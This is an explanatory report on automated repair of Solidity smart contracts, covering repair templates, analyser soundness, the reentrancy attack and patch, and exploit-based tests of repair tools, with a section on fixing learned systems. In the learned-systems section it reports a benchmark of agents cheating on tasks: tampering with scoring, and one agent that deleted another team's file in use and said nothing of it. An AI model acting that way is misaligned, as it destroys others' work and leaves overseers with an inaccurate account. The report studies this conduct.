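# Repair templates and verified patches: from Solidity contracts to learned systems

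## Programs, learned systems and the ways to fix them

In automated program repair, a tool corrects faulty programs. Some of these tools repair smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. Such a tool finds a familiar kind of fault and applies a repair template, which is a fixed edit with blanks that the tool fills in from the contract. It then runs an analyser on the result and, if the analyser no longer reports the fault, accepts the edit as a verified patch.

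The recipe also looks attractive for learned systems, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. These systems go wrong too, and retraining them is slow and uncertain. Whether the recipe carries over depends on details of both programs and learned systems.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, defines a smart contract as a program that runs on that ledger and consists of functions and data stored at a fixed address. Anyone can execute one of the functions by sending a transaction, which nobody can reverse. Programmers mostly write contracts in the language Solidity. A compiler turns Solidity code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's computers execute.

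The guide's example is a contract for a cupcake vending machine. It stores its owner's address and a table of who holds how many cupcakes, which starts with 100 in the machine. It has two functions. The first, `refill`, adds stock, and its first line checks that the caller is the owner. Anyone can call the second, `purchase`, which checks that the buyer has sent at least one ether (Ethereum's currency) per cupcake and that the machine has enough left, then moves the cupcakes from the machine's entry in the table to the buyer's.

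The example is faulty because `purchase` takes in ether but no function pays any out, so the ether would stay in the contract permanently. With ordinary software, the developer would release a corrected version. On Ethereum, nobody can change a program once it is at an address, as the companion guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains. This restriction is deliberate because it lets strangers rely on the code without trusting whoever wrote it, but it also stops the developer from fixing mistakes. In *ContractFix*, a paper on a template-based repair tool, Fang, Gao and colleagues (2023) conclude that developers must fix every vulnerability they know of before deployment.

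A missed fault can be very expensive. In 2017 someone destroyed a library contract that the Parity wallets depended on. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) reports that this permanently froze about 500,000 ether, then worth roughly US$150 million. The paper cites the incident as the standard case of a self-destruct function that doesn't properly check who may call it.

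Developers can work around immutability by deploying a proxy, a contract that stores the data and the address of a second contract, which contains the logic. The proxy forwards every call to that second contract. To upgrade, the developer deploys new logic and changes the stored address. Users must therefore trust whoever can change that address, and a badly guarded upgrade function gives attackers another way in. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined the nearly 51 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. Proxies made up 14.2% of them, and 32.2% of proxies allowed upgrades, so roughly one contract in twenty was an upgradeable proxy.

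### Static analysis, false alarms and misses

Testing a contract covers the runs somebody thought to try. Static analysis examines the contract without running it and draws conclusions about all its possible runs, including the unusual sequences of calls an attacker would look for.

The analyser needs a specification, a written condition that a program can check. For the vending machine, the intended condition might be "only the owner may add stock". Suppose the analyser uses a cruder condition, that every function that writes to the cupcake table must first compare the caller with the owner. `refill` passes. If the programmer forgets the comparison, the analyser correctly reports `refill`. But it also raises a false alarm about `purchase`, which needs to write to the table whenever a customer buys something. Now suppose the programmer keeps the comparison but types "not equal" for "equal",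 so that everybody except the owner can refill the machine. The analyser misses this error because the comparison is still there.

False alarms of this sort are common in practice. Securify, an analyser for Ethereum contracts, has a rule against unrestricted writes. When Fang and colleagues ran Securify on 4,640 real contracts, this rule produced more than 13,000 reports. They judged the rule too strict and most of the reports false, and they left that type of fault out of their repair tool.

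An analyser is sound if it never passes a program that violates the specification, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. In *Soundness and completeness*, Meyer notes that Rice's theorem rules out having both for any sufficiently interesting property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analyser that rejects every program is sound. It is harder to be sound and still pass most good programs. Meyer also stresses that neither term means anything until a person decides what counts as a violation. A sound analyser with the wrong specification does not protect against the fault its users had in mind.

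Analysers usually achieve soundness by over-approximation. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both sides, even if one can never occur. It therefore covers every real run, but also some impossible ones, which can cause false alarms. Full coverage of a large modern language tends to make the useful reports hard to find among the false alarms, so tool builders leave some behaviour uncovered. *In Defense of Soundiness* reports no known realistic whole-program tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. In a typical case, many analysers treat `eval`, a JavaScript function that executes text as code, as if it did nothing.

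Contracts are easier to analyse than most software, if only because Ethereum limits each one to 24 kilobytes. *HoRStify* (2023) presents an analyser that is proven sound for conditions about which values in a contract can influence which others. According to the same paper, Securify also aimed to be sound for such conditions, but other researchers' tests showed that it was not. Securify is one of the three analysers that ContractFix relies on.

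An analyser's reliability depends heavily on the type of fault. Abdelaziz and colleagues ran six analysers on 653 real contracts, 275 of them safe and 378 vulnerable. Slither, the tool that the developers in their survey used most, missed only 1 of 95 contracts with reentrancy (a flaw that lets an outsider call back into a function before it has updated its records), but wrongly flagged 16 of 90 safe ones. For unguarded self-destruct functions, the Parity fault, it missed 108 of 220 and wrongly flagged 23 of 89. A clean report from Slither is therefore good evidence against reentrancy but rather weak evidence against an unguarded self-destruct, even though the rule that only the owner may erase the contract sounds simpler to check. Bobadilla, Jin and Monperrus (2025) point out in *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* that when a tool accepts a patch because of such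 a report, the patch is only as well supported as the report is reliable.

### Learned systems

A learned system is also a program, but the part that a programmer writes is fairly short. This code takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and there may be billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through small adjustments over a very large number of examples.

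The system computes $z = f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$ a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each possible answer. A classifier picks the answer with the highest logit, or converts the logits to probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For example, if a road-sign classifier computes logits of 2.1 for "stop", 1.9 for "give way" and −0.5 for "speed limit", the probabilities are about 53%, 43% and 4%, and the answer is "stop". If the logit for "stop" were 0.3 lower, the answer would be "give way".

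A language model applies the same kind of function repeatedly. Its input is the text so far, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and each pass through the network produces one logit for each of them. The program around the network picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A page of text therefore results from many hundreds of choices, each dependent on the earlier ones, and the same request can produce different pages.

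An agent is a language model whose surrounding program treats some of the model's output as commands. When the model produces a command in an agreed format, such as one to search the web or delete a file, the program executes it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The operations the program can execute for the model are called tools. With tools, a bad output can do damage before any human has read it.

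Bad outputs remain frequent enough to measure. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in early December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent was assigned to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams' software needs. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

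Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, so the rates may differ in everyday use. If the lowest rate held there, an agent that handled a thousand tasks a day would cheat on eight of them.

### Four places to make a repair

The first possibility is output repair, which changes or replaces the model's output before it takes effect and leaves the weights alone. For the road-sign classifier, this can be as little as subtracting 0.3 from one logit. For the agent that deleted the file, it might mean holding back a closing message that omits the deletion and substituting one that mentions it. Output repair requires checking every output, with some delay, for as long as the system is in use, because the unchanged model will keep producing the same fault. But almost anyone who stands between the model and its user can do it, including a company that only rents the model. Such a company often sees only the finished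 text and not the logits, which limits what it can change.

To save the file, the repair has to act on the command, because an honest closing message would not have brought the file back. The program that executes the agent's commands can check each one first and block or alter those that violate a specification, a practice known as run-time enforcement. Whoever operates the tools can do this, even if the model belongs to someone else. They need a condition that a program can check, such as "delete no file that another team has opened this week", and records of who opened which files. False alarms are a problem here too, because each command that the check blocks by mistake holds up legitimate work.

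The other two repairs change the model itself. A direct edit, or weight repair, computes a small change to the weights so that stated conditions hold, without a new training run. Some methods also supply a proof that the conditions hold afterwards. The edit is computed once and adds little or no computation to later outputs. Because the same weights contribute to many outputs, an edit that fixes one fault can spoil behaviour that was fine before. Only someone who has the weights can attempt it. Gray Swan notes "closed weights" for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models among its newest reports, so only OpenAI and Google can edit them. Outsiders can edit open-weight models, which anyone may download, and these have many faults to repair. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, lists open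 models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers.

Developers usually fix a learned system by retraining it. They collect examples of the fault and of the behaviour they would prefer, then run the training procedure again, usually starting from the existing weights, any or all of which may change. This requires access to the weights, data, computing power and a new round of tests. Because retraining works from examples, it can fix faults that nobody knows how to state as a condition. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that the fault is gone, and developers find out whether it worked by measuring rates like Gray Swan's.

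A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights at any time, so there is less pressure than on Ethereum to get everything right before release. (Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded are closer to deployed contracts, because the developer cannot recall them.) But a network is harder to analyse than a contract. The condition on the vending machine refers to an owner, a caller and a table, all of which appear by name in the program, and an analyser can trace them along every path through a few kilobytes of code. Anyone who holds a network's weights can read them all, but none is labelled "file that another team is using", and producing each token takes billions of multiplications. Repairing a trained network therefore requires a substitute for the analysis used on contracts.

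## How a Solidity vulnerability is patched from a template

ContractFix uses static analysis to find a fault, fill in the patch template and check the result. Its successor, vFix, appeared in 2024. In *VFIX*, Fang, Gao and colleagues present the new tool as an aid to maintaining upgradeable contracts, but its design and test results are largely the same as ContractFix's.

### Which reports to act on

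Both tools first run Securify, Slither and SmartCheck on the contract and keep a report only when at least two of the three agree, because a single analyser would raise too many false alarms. Securify, for instance, reports reentrancy whenever a function writes to the contract's permanent storage after calling another contract. *sGUARD* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2021) gives an example of a harmless function that breaks this rule. It sets the customer's balance to zero, pays the customer and then adds one to a count of withdrawals. The payment doesn't depend on the count, so an attacker gains nothing by calling the function again before the count changes.

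On 94 real contracts, Slither reported 461 cases of reentrancy and Securify reported 107. Only 23 remained after the vote and a filter that removes faults the templates cannot repair. Fang and colleagues checked these by hand and found them all genuine.

The vote also discards any genuine fault that only one analyser can detect, so ContractFix can leave a fault unpatched even though one of its own analysers reported it. SmartCheck reported no reentrancy, so in practice Slither and Securify must both report it. (Only Securify looks for missing input checks, so the tools skip the vote for those.) *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three static analysers on 32 contracts into which language models had inserted faults. The analysers' coverage was complementary and incomplete, which suggests that a majority vote would discard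 some genuine faults. The vote still makes some sense for a repair tool, since acting on a false alarm means rewriting code that worked.

### The refund function

Reentrancy is the fault that best illustrates the method. In 2016 an attacker used it to take about $50 million from TheDAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract. Reentrancy still causes losses. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in the security organisation's list of the main contract risks, cites a $42 million loss at the trading platform GMX in July 2025.

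Fang and colleagues illustrate the fault with a function that refunds a customer's deposit. With shorter names and in current syntax, it looks like this:

```solidity
1  function refund() public {
2      require(balance[msg.sender] > 0);
3      msg.sender.call{value: balance[msg.sender]}("");
4      balance[msg.sender] = 0;
5      lastPaid[msg.sender] = block.timestamp;
6  }
```

`msg.sender` is the address that called the function. Line 2 cancels the call if the table lists no money for that address. Line 3 sends the money, line 4 sets the table entry to zero and line 5 records the date.

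The problem starts at line 3, because sending ether to a contract also runs that contract's fallback function. Suppose the refund contract holds 10 ether from other customers, and an attacker's contract deposits 1 ether and calls `refund`. The check on line 2 passes, and line 3 sends 1 ether, which runs the attacker's fallback function. That function calls `refund` again. Line 4 has not run yet, so the attacker's balance in the table is still 1 ether, line 2 passes again, and line 3 sends another ether. The fallback function keeps calling `refund` until the refund contract has only 1 ether left. The ten unfinished calls reach line 4 and set the attacker's balance to zero only after the attacker has received 10 ether for a deposit of 1.

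The patch puts the payment last:

```solidity
1  function refund() public {
2      require(balance[msg.sender] > 0);
3      uint amount = balance[msg.sender];
4      balance[msg.sender] = 0;
5      lastPaid[msg.sender] = block.timestamp;
6      msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
7  }
```

If the attacker re-enters from line 6, the table entry is already zero, so line 2 rejects the call. Line 3 stores the old balance in a temporary variable so that line 6 can still send it. For an honest customer, the patch changes neither the amount received nor the final state of the table. *Security Considerations*, in Solidity's official documentation, recommends this order under the name Checks-Effects-Interactions.

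The template has blanks for the external call, the writes that have to move ahead of it, and the variables that need a temporary copy. ContractFix fills them using data-flow analysis, which records where the function creates, reads and changes each variable. It also summarizes which stored variables every other function changes, so that it can follow effects across calls.

The tool also needs pointer analysis to determine when two names refer to the same data. Otherwise, it might move a write past a statement that reads the same data under another name. This analysis takes a lot of computation in many languages. But Solidity allows such references only for a few types, and Fang and colleagues found them in just 1.6% of nearly 200,000 assignments in real contracts, so a fairly crude version is enough.

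ContractFix then converts the patched code back to Solidity and runs the analysers again. The patched `refund` no longer has a write after the call, so it satisfies Securify's rule. ContractFix took about 19 minutes per contract on average, nearly all of it spent running the analysers. Writing the patch took less than four seconds.

### When statements can move, and when a lock is needed

A write can move ahead of the call if it doesn't depend on the call. If the call reads a variable that the write will change, as in `refund`, the call can read a temporary copy of the old value instead. If the write depends on another statement that follows the call, the tool moves both and keeps their order.

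One of the real contracts that ContractFix patched holds tokens for later release. Before the patch, it checked that it held enough tokens by calling the token contract, then wrote six values to storage. The patch saves the old total of unreleased tokens, performs all six writes, and then runs the check using the saved total. If the check fails, `require` cancels the transaction and undoes the writes.

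The write cannot be moved before the call when it needs the call's result. For example, a contract that buys tokens from another contract cannot record how many it received before the purchase. Fang and colleagues describe this obstacle as an anti-dependence (a write after a read of the same data) or an output dependence (a write after a write). Those labels are imprecise, since `refund` also contains an anti-dependence, which a temporary copy removes. Their explanation that the write has to wait for the call to finish is clearer.

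For such cases the design has a second template, a lock. The patch adds a stored true-or-false variable. The function stops immediately if the variable is true. Otherwise it sets the variable to true, then back to false at the end, so a second call fails while the first is still running. Fang and colleagues found that the lock added about 25,000 gas per transaction, where gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Moving statements added only 5, so both tools prefer it. Fang and colleagues list as a limitation of vFix that it does not currently use the lock, because of its cost. Thirty of the faults they tested went unpatched, though a lock would have fixed them.

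The price has since fallen because Ethereum now offers transient storage, which the network clears after each transaction. Each read or write costs 100 gas (Solidity, 2024), so a lock that reads once and writes twice would cost around 300. According to a later Ethereum Improvement Proposal, that is still high enough to discourage languages from adding locks by default.

A lock also has to cover the right functions. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a locked `withdraw` function and an unlocked `transfer` function share a table of balances. While `withdraw` is paying out, the contract has not yet zeroed the attacker's balance, so the attacker can call `transfer` to move it to a second account and end up with both the ether and the balance. *Elysium* (Torres, Jonker and State, 2022) therefore puts the same lock on every function that writes to the shared variable. Reordering prevents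 this attack without extra work, because the balance would already be zero when the attacker called `transfer`.

The choice of template can also affect the final check. A function with a lock may still write to storage after the external call, if only to release the lock. An analyser that applies Securify's simple rule would keep reporting the function, even though the attack no longer works.

### The other three templates

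The second type of fault is an unhandled failure. Solidity's `send` function returns `false` if a payment fails, but the program carries on unless the programmer checks the result. Torres and colleagues give the example of a prize contract that marks the prize as claimed although the winner has received nothing. The template wraps the payment in `require`, so a failed payment cancels the whole transaction. They point out that this can create a new problem, because the function can never finish if the recipient always rejects payment.

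The third type is a missing input check. When a caller leaves out an argument, Ethereum fills in a default value, which for an address is zero. The template finds address parameters that appear in no `require` statement and adds a check that each is nonzero. In Fang and colleagues' example, a token transfer already checks the amount, so the patch adds checks only for the sender and the recipient.

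The last template fixes locked ether, the fault in the cupcake vending machine, which accepts money that nobody can take out. ContractFix adds a `withdraw` function that only the owner can call, for an amount no greater than the contract's balance. To find the owner, it searches the contract's constructor (the code that runs once, at deployment) and those of its parent contracts for a variable that stores the deployer's address, and creates one if there is none. This patch is the longest, at about 17 changed lines per contract, compared with two to four for each of the others.

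### What the tools leave out

Fang and colleagues chose these four types on the basis of their Securify run, which produced 33,516 reports in all.

| Fault | Reports | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input check | 13,987 | Zero-address check |
| Unrestricted write | 13,024 | None: most reports are false alarms |
| Locked ether | 3,158 | Withdraw function |
| Transaction order (two types) | 2,720 | None: the cause lies in the blockchain |
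| Reentrancy | 505 | Reordering or a lock |
| Unhandled failure | 122 | Return-value check |

The four supported types account for 53% of the reports, but the tools can repair only some of these. Missing input checks make up nearly four-fifths of the supported reports, and the tools act only on those that concern addresses. In the later tests, 131 of 979 reports of missing input checks qualified. Without this type, the supported share would be 11%.

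This restriction exists because zero is almost never a sensible address, whereas a whole number can have a wide range of legitimate values. It may be impossible to tell from the code whether an order for 10,000 cupcakes is a mistake. The tools also cannot determine the valid range for raw bytes and programmer-defined types.

Templates also can't fix vulnerabilities that depend on transaction order, but for a different reason. Whoever assembles a block decides which transaction comes first, so a price may change between a customer's decision to buy and the purchase. Editing the contract doesn't change how blocks are assembled, and changing Ethereum would require everyone who runs its software to upgrade.

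The tools skip reentrancy faults where the result of an external call determines whether a write happens, because they cannot verify what an unknown contract will do. The faulty example in Solidity's documentation is one of these, since it zeroes the customer's share only if the payment succeeded. The tools also skip writes that depend on the time, on the grounds that moving them would change their meaning. This seems stricter than necessary, because the block's timestamp stays the same throughout a transaction, and the patch for `refund` moves such a write.

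### Related tools

*Mitigating Error Propagation in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides contract repair into four families, based on templates, search, language models, and generation followed by formal verification. ContractFix and sGuard both use templates. sGuard follows the possible paths through a contract's bytecode and inserts locks and arithmetic checks where it finds a fault. Elysium fills its templates from bytecode and inserts them into the bytecode, because only about 153,000 of 49 million contracts had public source code in March 2022. *Tips* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses 12 templates for eight types of fault. Its reordering template fixed only 12 of 42 reentrancy faults and failed on the others mostly because the write was in a different block of code from the call. Replacing the call with a payment function that leaves the recipient too little gas to re-enter fixed 38.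 *SmartFix* (So and Oh, 2023) searches for combinations of six small templates and tests each candidate with a formal verifier. One combination moves the write ahead of the payment and cancels the transaction if the payment fails, which suits faults like the one in Solidity's documentation. In *SCPatcher* (2026), a language model writes the patch, guided by patterns from 5,000 verified contracts.

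### What makes a fault suitable for a template

Reentrancy suits a template because the fix hardly depends on what the contract is for. An honest customer has no need to request a refund while another is still in progress. The fault is visible in the order of the statements, and the template's blanks can be filled in from the contract's code.

The patch for an unguarded self-destruct function is a single line that compares the caller with whoever should have the right to destroy the contract. Nguyen and colleagues decline to repair this fault because they cannot know who that is. Torres and colleagues assume that it is the contract's creator. TIPS looks for a variable with a name such as "owner", "creator" or "admin" and, if it finds none, picks an address variable at random. An analyser that only tests whether the function checks its caller would pass all of these patches, including one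 that gives the right to the wrong person.

When ContractFix adds a `withdraw` function for the owner, the patch relies on a similar guess. The guess is surely right for the vending machine. But if a contract collects deposits and its programmer forgot to write the refund function, the same patch lets the owner take the customers' money.

A template can also remove the reported fault and leave the programmer's actual mistake in place. So and Oh describe a token contract, DimonCoin, in which the programmer had written three comparisons backwards. One was the test for overflow (a sum too large to store, which wraps round to a small number), so the contract transferred tokens only when an overflow occurred. After So and Oh altered the contract so that sGuard could process it, sGuard applied its usual template and replaced each addition with one that stops on overflow. This prevented the overflow,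 but the patched function could no longer transfer any tokens. SmartFix instead reversed the three comparisons, and its verifier proved that the addition could no longer overflow.

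## What a verified patch guarantees, and how patches fare against exploits

In its last step, ContractFix accepts a patch once the analysers no longer report the faults it was meant to repair. The patched contract can still be vulnerable, most obviously through a fault for which ContractFix has no template. Fang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write in their abstract that this step "guarantees the patched contract to be free of vulnerabilities".

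### What the re-check establishes

Let $c'$ be the patched contract and $F$ the list of faults that the tool chose to repair. For each fault $f$ in the list, the analyser checks a condition $\varphi_f$, such as "no write to storage follows an external call". It does so within a model $M$ of how Ethereum executes contracts. At best, a clean re-check establishes that

$$\text{for every } f \in F \text{ and every run } r \text{ of } c' \text{ that is possible in } M,\quad r \text{ satisfies } \varphi_f.$$

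For this to mean that an attack no longer works, three premises have to hold:

1. The analyser is sound for this fault. It never passes a contract that violates $\varphi_f$, and $\varphi_f$ really does rule the fault out.
2. The fault is in $F$, so the tool must have detected it and decided to repair it.
3. The model $M$ covers everything that can happen to the contract on the real Ethereum.

The premise about detection is needed even with a sound analyser, which would report every fault, because ContractFix's vote and filter discard some reports. If only Securify reports a case of reentrancy, that fault never enters $F$, and the patch can pass while the fault is still there. If every analyser missed the fault the first time, the same analysers will probably miss it again.

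The statement also leaves out what the contract is supposed to do. If every function reverted the transaction on its first line, the contract would be safe from reentrancy but useless.

### Whether the analysers are sound

ContractFix depends heavily on Securify, especially for reentrancy and missing input checks. *Securify* (Tsankov, Gervais and colleagues, 2018) presented the analyser as able to prove a contract safe or unsafe with respect to a given property. *eThor* (Schneidewind, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that Securify has neither a soundness proof nor a formal description of Ethereum's bytecode on which to base one, and gives counterexamples to most of Securify's rules.

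One of the affected rules is "no writes after call", which the reordered `refund` function satisfies. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2021), a contract that matches Securify's pattern for this rule can still break the rule or allow reentrancy. The paper also describes two contracts with identical `withdraw` functions, one open to a reentrancy attack and the other safe. Because the difference lies elsewhere in the contract, an analyser that examines each function in isolation cannot be sound for reentrancy.

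*HoRStify* traces some of Securify's errors to their cause with very small contracts. One of them contains this function:

```solidity
function flipper() public {
    if (uint(msg.sender) * 0 == 0) { test = !test; }
}
```

The condition multiplies the caller's address by zero, so it is always true and anyone can change `test`. Securify still reports that the caller's identity restricts the write, because the caller appears in the expression. ContractFix doesn't repair unrestricted writes, but Securify's other rules rely on the same analysis of which values depend on which.

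A clean report from Securify is therefore far from a proof. The argument that the reordered `refund` is safe still holds, because it is made in terms of table entries and doesn't depend on Securify.

Schneidewind and colleagues proved their analyser, eThor, sound against a formal description of Ethereum's bytecode, then checked the implementation on 604 of Ethereum's official tests. On real contracts, eThor caught every vulnerable one but wrongly flagged about 20% of the safe ones, and it finished on only 95% of a representative set. ZEUS, an earlier analyser whose developers also claimed soundness, raised almost no false alarms but caught only 11.4% of the vulnerable contracts. A repair tool that used eThor to re-check its patches would have a much better guarantee against reentrancy, but would probably reject a fair number of good patches.

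Mistakes about the platform are harder to spot. A contract that spins a roulette wheel by taking the block's timestamp modulo 37 looks unpredictable, but whoever assembles the block can choose the timestamp within a plausible range and so pick the winning number. An analyser built on the assumption that nobody can choose the timestamp would miss this. Mistakes about the compiler matter too. Bobadilla and colleagues found seven contracts in a standard collection labelled with the wrong compiler version. As a result, the same source code behaved differently and the reported faults disappeared.

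### ContractFix's own results

Fang and colleagues counted a ContractFix patch as successful only if the analysers stopped reporting the fault and the patched contract passed a set of tests. They wrote 446 test cases that exercise the faulty behaviour and built more from the contracts' past transactions. By this standard, ContractFix repaired 565 of 601 faults, or 94%.

The total combines two groups of faults. In 94 real contracts, ContractFix repaired 345 of 351 faults. Two of the six failures were reentrancy patches whose temporary variables exceeded Ethereum's limit on stack depth, and the others came mainly from syntax errors in the generated code. The remaining 250 were reentrancy faults that other researchers had inserted into 50 contracts. ContractFix repaired 220 of these, and Fang and colleagues verified the patches by hand because the contracts had no transaction history. The success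 rate for the real contracts counts only faults that the tool had already selected as repairable, so it does not measure how many faults the analysers missed.

Separate evidence supports the claim that patches preserve behaviour. Fang and colleagues credit the data-flow analysis, which prevents a template from moving a statement past another that depends on it. That is a good reason to expect few changes in behaviour, but they don't prove it, and the re-check doesn't examine it. They support the claim with the tests and a replay of past transactions. They collected 5,000 transactions for each of 25 contracts and ran all 125,000 on both the original and the patched versions, which ended in the same state every time. The patches also added little gas, at most 189 units on average in any group of contracts.

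The replay is strong evidence that ordinary customers would notice nothing. It is weaker evidence about unusual use, because a working patch has to change the outcome whenever the fault takes effect. If a payment had failed during the replay, for example, the original contract would have carried on and the patched one would have cancelled the transaction. The states never differed, so the 125,000 transactions presumably included no such case. They also could not have called the `withdraw` function that ContractFix adds to release locked ether, because it did not exist when customers sent them. The replay therefore cannot show whether the patch lets the wrong person take the money.

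A developer who runs ContractFix on a new contract gets only the re-check, because there are no past transactions to replay and someone would have to write the tests.

### Running the exploits

Bobadilla and colleagues tested repair tools by running exploits against the patched contracts. They identified 19 tools for Ethereum, found public code for 15, installed 11 and got seven to run. They couldn't install ContractFix because its code lacked packages it needs. They installed vFix but couldn't run it, because its documentation doesn't explain how to supply it with the analysers' reports. Both tools therefore remain untested against these exploits.

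Bobadilla and colleagues took their contracts from SmartBugs-Curated, a collection of 143 vulnerable contracts with labelled faults. They spent up to an hour per contract trying to write a working exploit and succeeded for 91. Most of the rest had faults that do no harm in practice, for example because only the owner can reach them. Each exploit is a program that deploys the contract on a local blockchain, carries out the attack and checks whether it worked. They also wrote harmless transactions that use the same part of the contract as intended. A patch counted as a success only if the exploit failed and the harmless transactions still went through.

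| Tool | How it writes patches | Contracts that passed the re-check | Exploits stopped (of 91) | Contracts with broken functions (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolGPT | Language model | 88 of 97 | 67 (74%) | 7 |
| SmartFix | Search and formal verifier | 48 of 51 | 48 (53%) | 4 |
| TIPS | Templates | 81 of 82 | 45 (49%) | 1 |
| sGuard+ | Templates | 70 of 70 | 44 (48%) | 0 |
| sGuard | Templates | 2 of 35 | 30 (33%) | 1 |
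| Elysium | Templates, in bytecode | 52 of 52 | 29 (32%) | 26 |
| SmartShield | Templates, in bytecode | 38 of 59 | 26 (29%) | 21 |

The re-check and exploit columns have different denominators, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be a mistake. For the re-check, Bobadilla and colleagues took the contracts, out of all 143, in which the tool's own detector had found the labelled fault, and checked whether the same detector still found it after the repair. A contract passed if any one of its patches did, which favours SolGPT and TIPS, the only tools that wrote several patches per contract. The exploit column covers the 91 contracts with a working exploit, whether or not the tool had detected anything.

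SmartFix shows that a stronger checker doesn't guarantee that patches preserve a contract's behaviour. It accepts patches that pass a formal verifier, yet four of its patched contracts no longer worked properly. The verifier had conditions for the faults but no full specification of what each contract should do, such as programmers supply for proof-checked code.

### Why the re-check and the exploits disagree

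Many exploits succeeded because the tool never detected the fault. sGuard detected the labelled fault in 35 of the 143 contracts and SolGPT in 97, while no detector found it in 24. Among the contracts with exploits, sGuard, SmartFix and TIPS stopped nearly as many exploits as they detected faults, so better detection would probably help these three more than better templates. SolGPT stopped more exploits than it detected faults, because the language model also rewrote code that Slither had not warned about.

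Elysium's detectors found no remaining faults in any of the 52 contracts, but the tool stopped only 29 exploits. Some of its patches must have passed this re-check and then failed when somebody used or attacked the contract. The two totals alone don't show this, because 52 of the 143 contracts have no exploit, and those could be the 52 that passed. But Bobadilla and colleagues also compared detection and success on the 91 contracts with exploits. There, Elysium detected more faults than it stopped exploits, and its patches for all the detected faults passed the re-check.

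Elysium failed in all 26 attempts to patch reentrancy. Its template for this fault, a lock, is reasonable, so the trouble probably lies in how it inserts the patch. Bytecode has no variable names or types. Torres and colleagues describe how Elysium has to guess a number's size from the bit pattern the compiler uses to trim it, find unused storage for the lock, and correct the jump addresses after the new instructions shift the code. Bobadilla and colleagues also attribute the 26 contracts that Elysium broke to the missing context.

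sGuard suffered from the opposite error. Only two of its 35 contracts passed the re-check, yet its patches stopped 30 exploits, so at least 28 of the patches that worked had not passed. sGuard's detector looks for risky sequences of instructions and ignores protective code around them, so it keeps reporting a fault after the patch has made it harmless. sGuard+ uses similar templates with a different detector, and all 70 of its contracts passed. Both tools stopped 25 of the 26 reentrancy exploits. If sGuard had delivered only the patches that passed its own detector, its users would have lost nearly all of the benefit.

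One TIPS patch for reentrancy blocks the attack by making the function useless. The original contract sends the customer's balance and then sets it to zero. The patch reverses the two steps without first saving the balance, so the function always sends zero, even to legitimate customers. SmartFix repaired the same contract correctly by storing the old balance in a temporary variable, as ContractFix's template does. The harmless transactions exposed the difference between the two patches, which an exploit alone would not have done because the attack fails against both.

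The patches for bad randomness show the limits of testing with exploits. Contracts with this fault compute a supposedly random number in a way that an attacker can predict. All the patches that Bobadilla and colleagues reviewed replaced the hash function. The exploit still used the old function, so it predicted the wrong number and failed. But the new number is just as predictable, and an attacker could presumably adapt the exploit by changing the same line. These patches passed both the exploit test and the functional test but left the flaw in place.

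Bobadilla and colleagues also read 111 successful patches by hand and judged 108 correct. The other three broke legitimate behaviour that the harmless transactions had not covered. In one case, a proxy used a call that runs another contract's code on the proxy's own data. A tool replaced it with an ordinary call, which stopped the attack but changed what the proxy does. The 108 seem to include the randomness patches, so "correct" is a slight overstatement.

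Results vary a good deal with the type of fault. Each of the five tools that edit source code stopped at least 25 of the 26 reentrancy exploits. Of the 16 access-control exploits, the template tools sGuard, sGuard+ and TIPS stopped three, four and two, while SmartFix stopped ten and SolGPT stopped 11. This fits the distinction between faults whose repair is much the same in every contract and faults whose repair depends on who should have which rights. The reentrancy results also suggest that ContractFix's reordering would do well against such exploits, but confirming this would require getting ContractFix to run. Of all 91 exploits, 80 were stopped by at least one tool, but no tool stopped any of the four that make a contract unusable for others.

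SmartBugs-Curated includes artificial contracts as well as real ones, and Bobadilla and colleagues warn that it doesn't reflect the complexity of real contracts. So the success rates are probably higher than they would be on real contracts.

### Patches written by language models

SolGPT's lead came from GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. Research in 2026 has moved further in this direction. A language model can attempt to repair faults that no template covers, but its patches can differ between attempts, so this approach relies more on the final check.

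In *SCPatcher*, that check is Slither. The model DeepSeek-V3 writes a patch, and if Slither still reports the fault, the model tries again with step-by-step reasoning. Of 200 vulnerable contracts, 147 passed after the first stage and a total of 163 after the second. The 81.5% success rate is the share of contracts that passed Slither, the same tool used to select patches for a second attempt. The paper warns that patches may fit the detector without behaving correctly. This concern is greatest for weak access control, one of the five fault types included, because Slither missed nearly half of the unguarded self-destruct functions in tests by Abdelaziz and colleagues.

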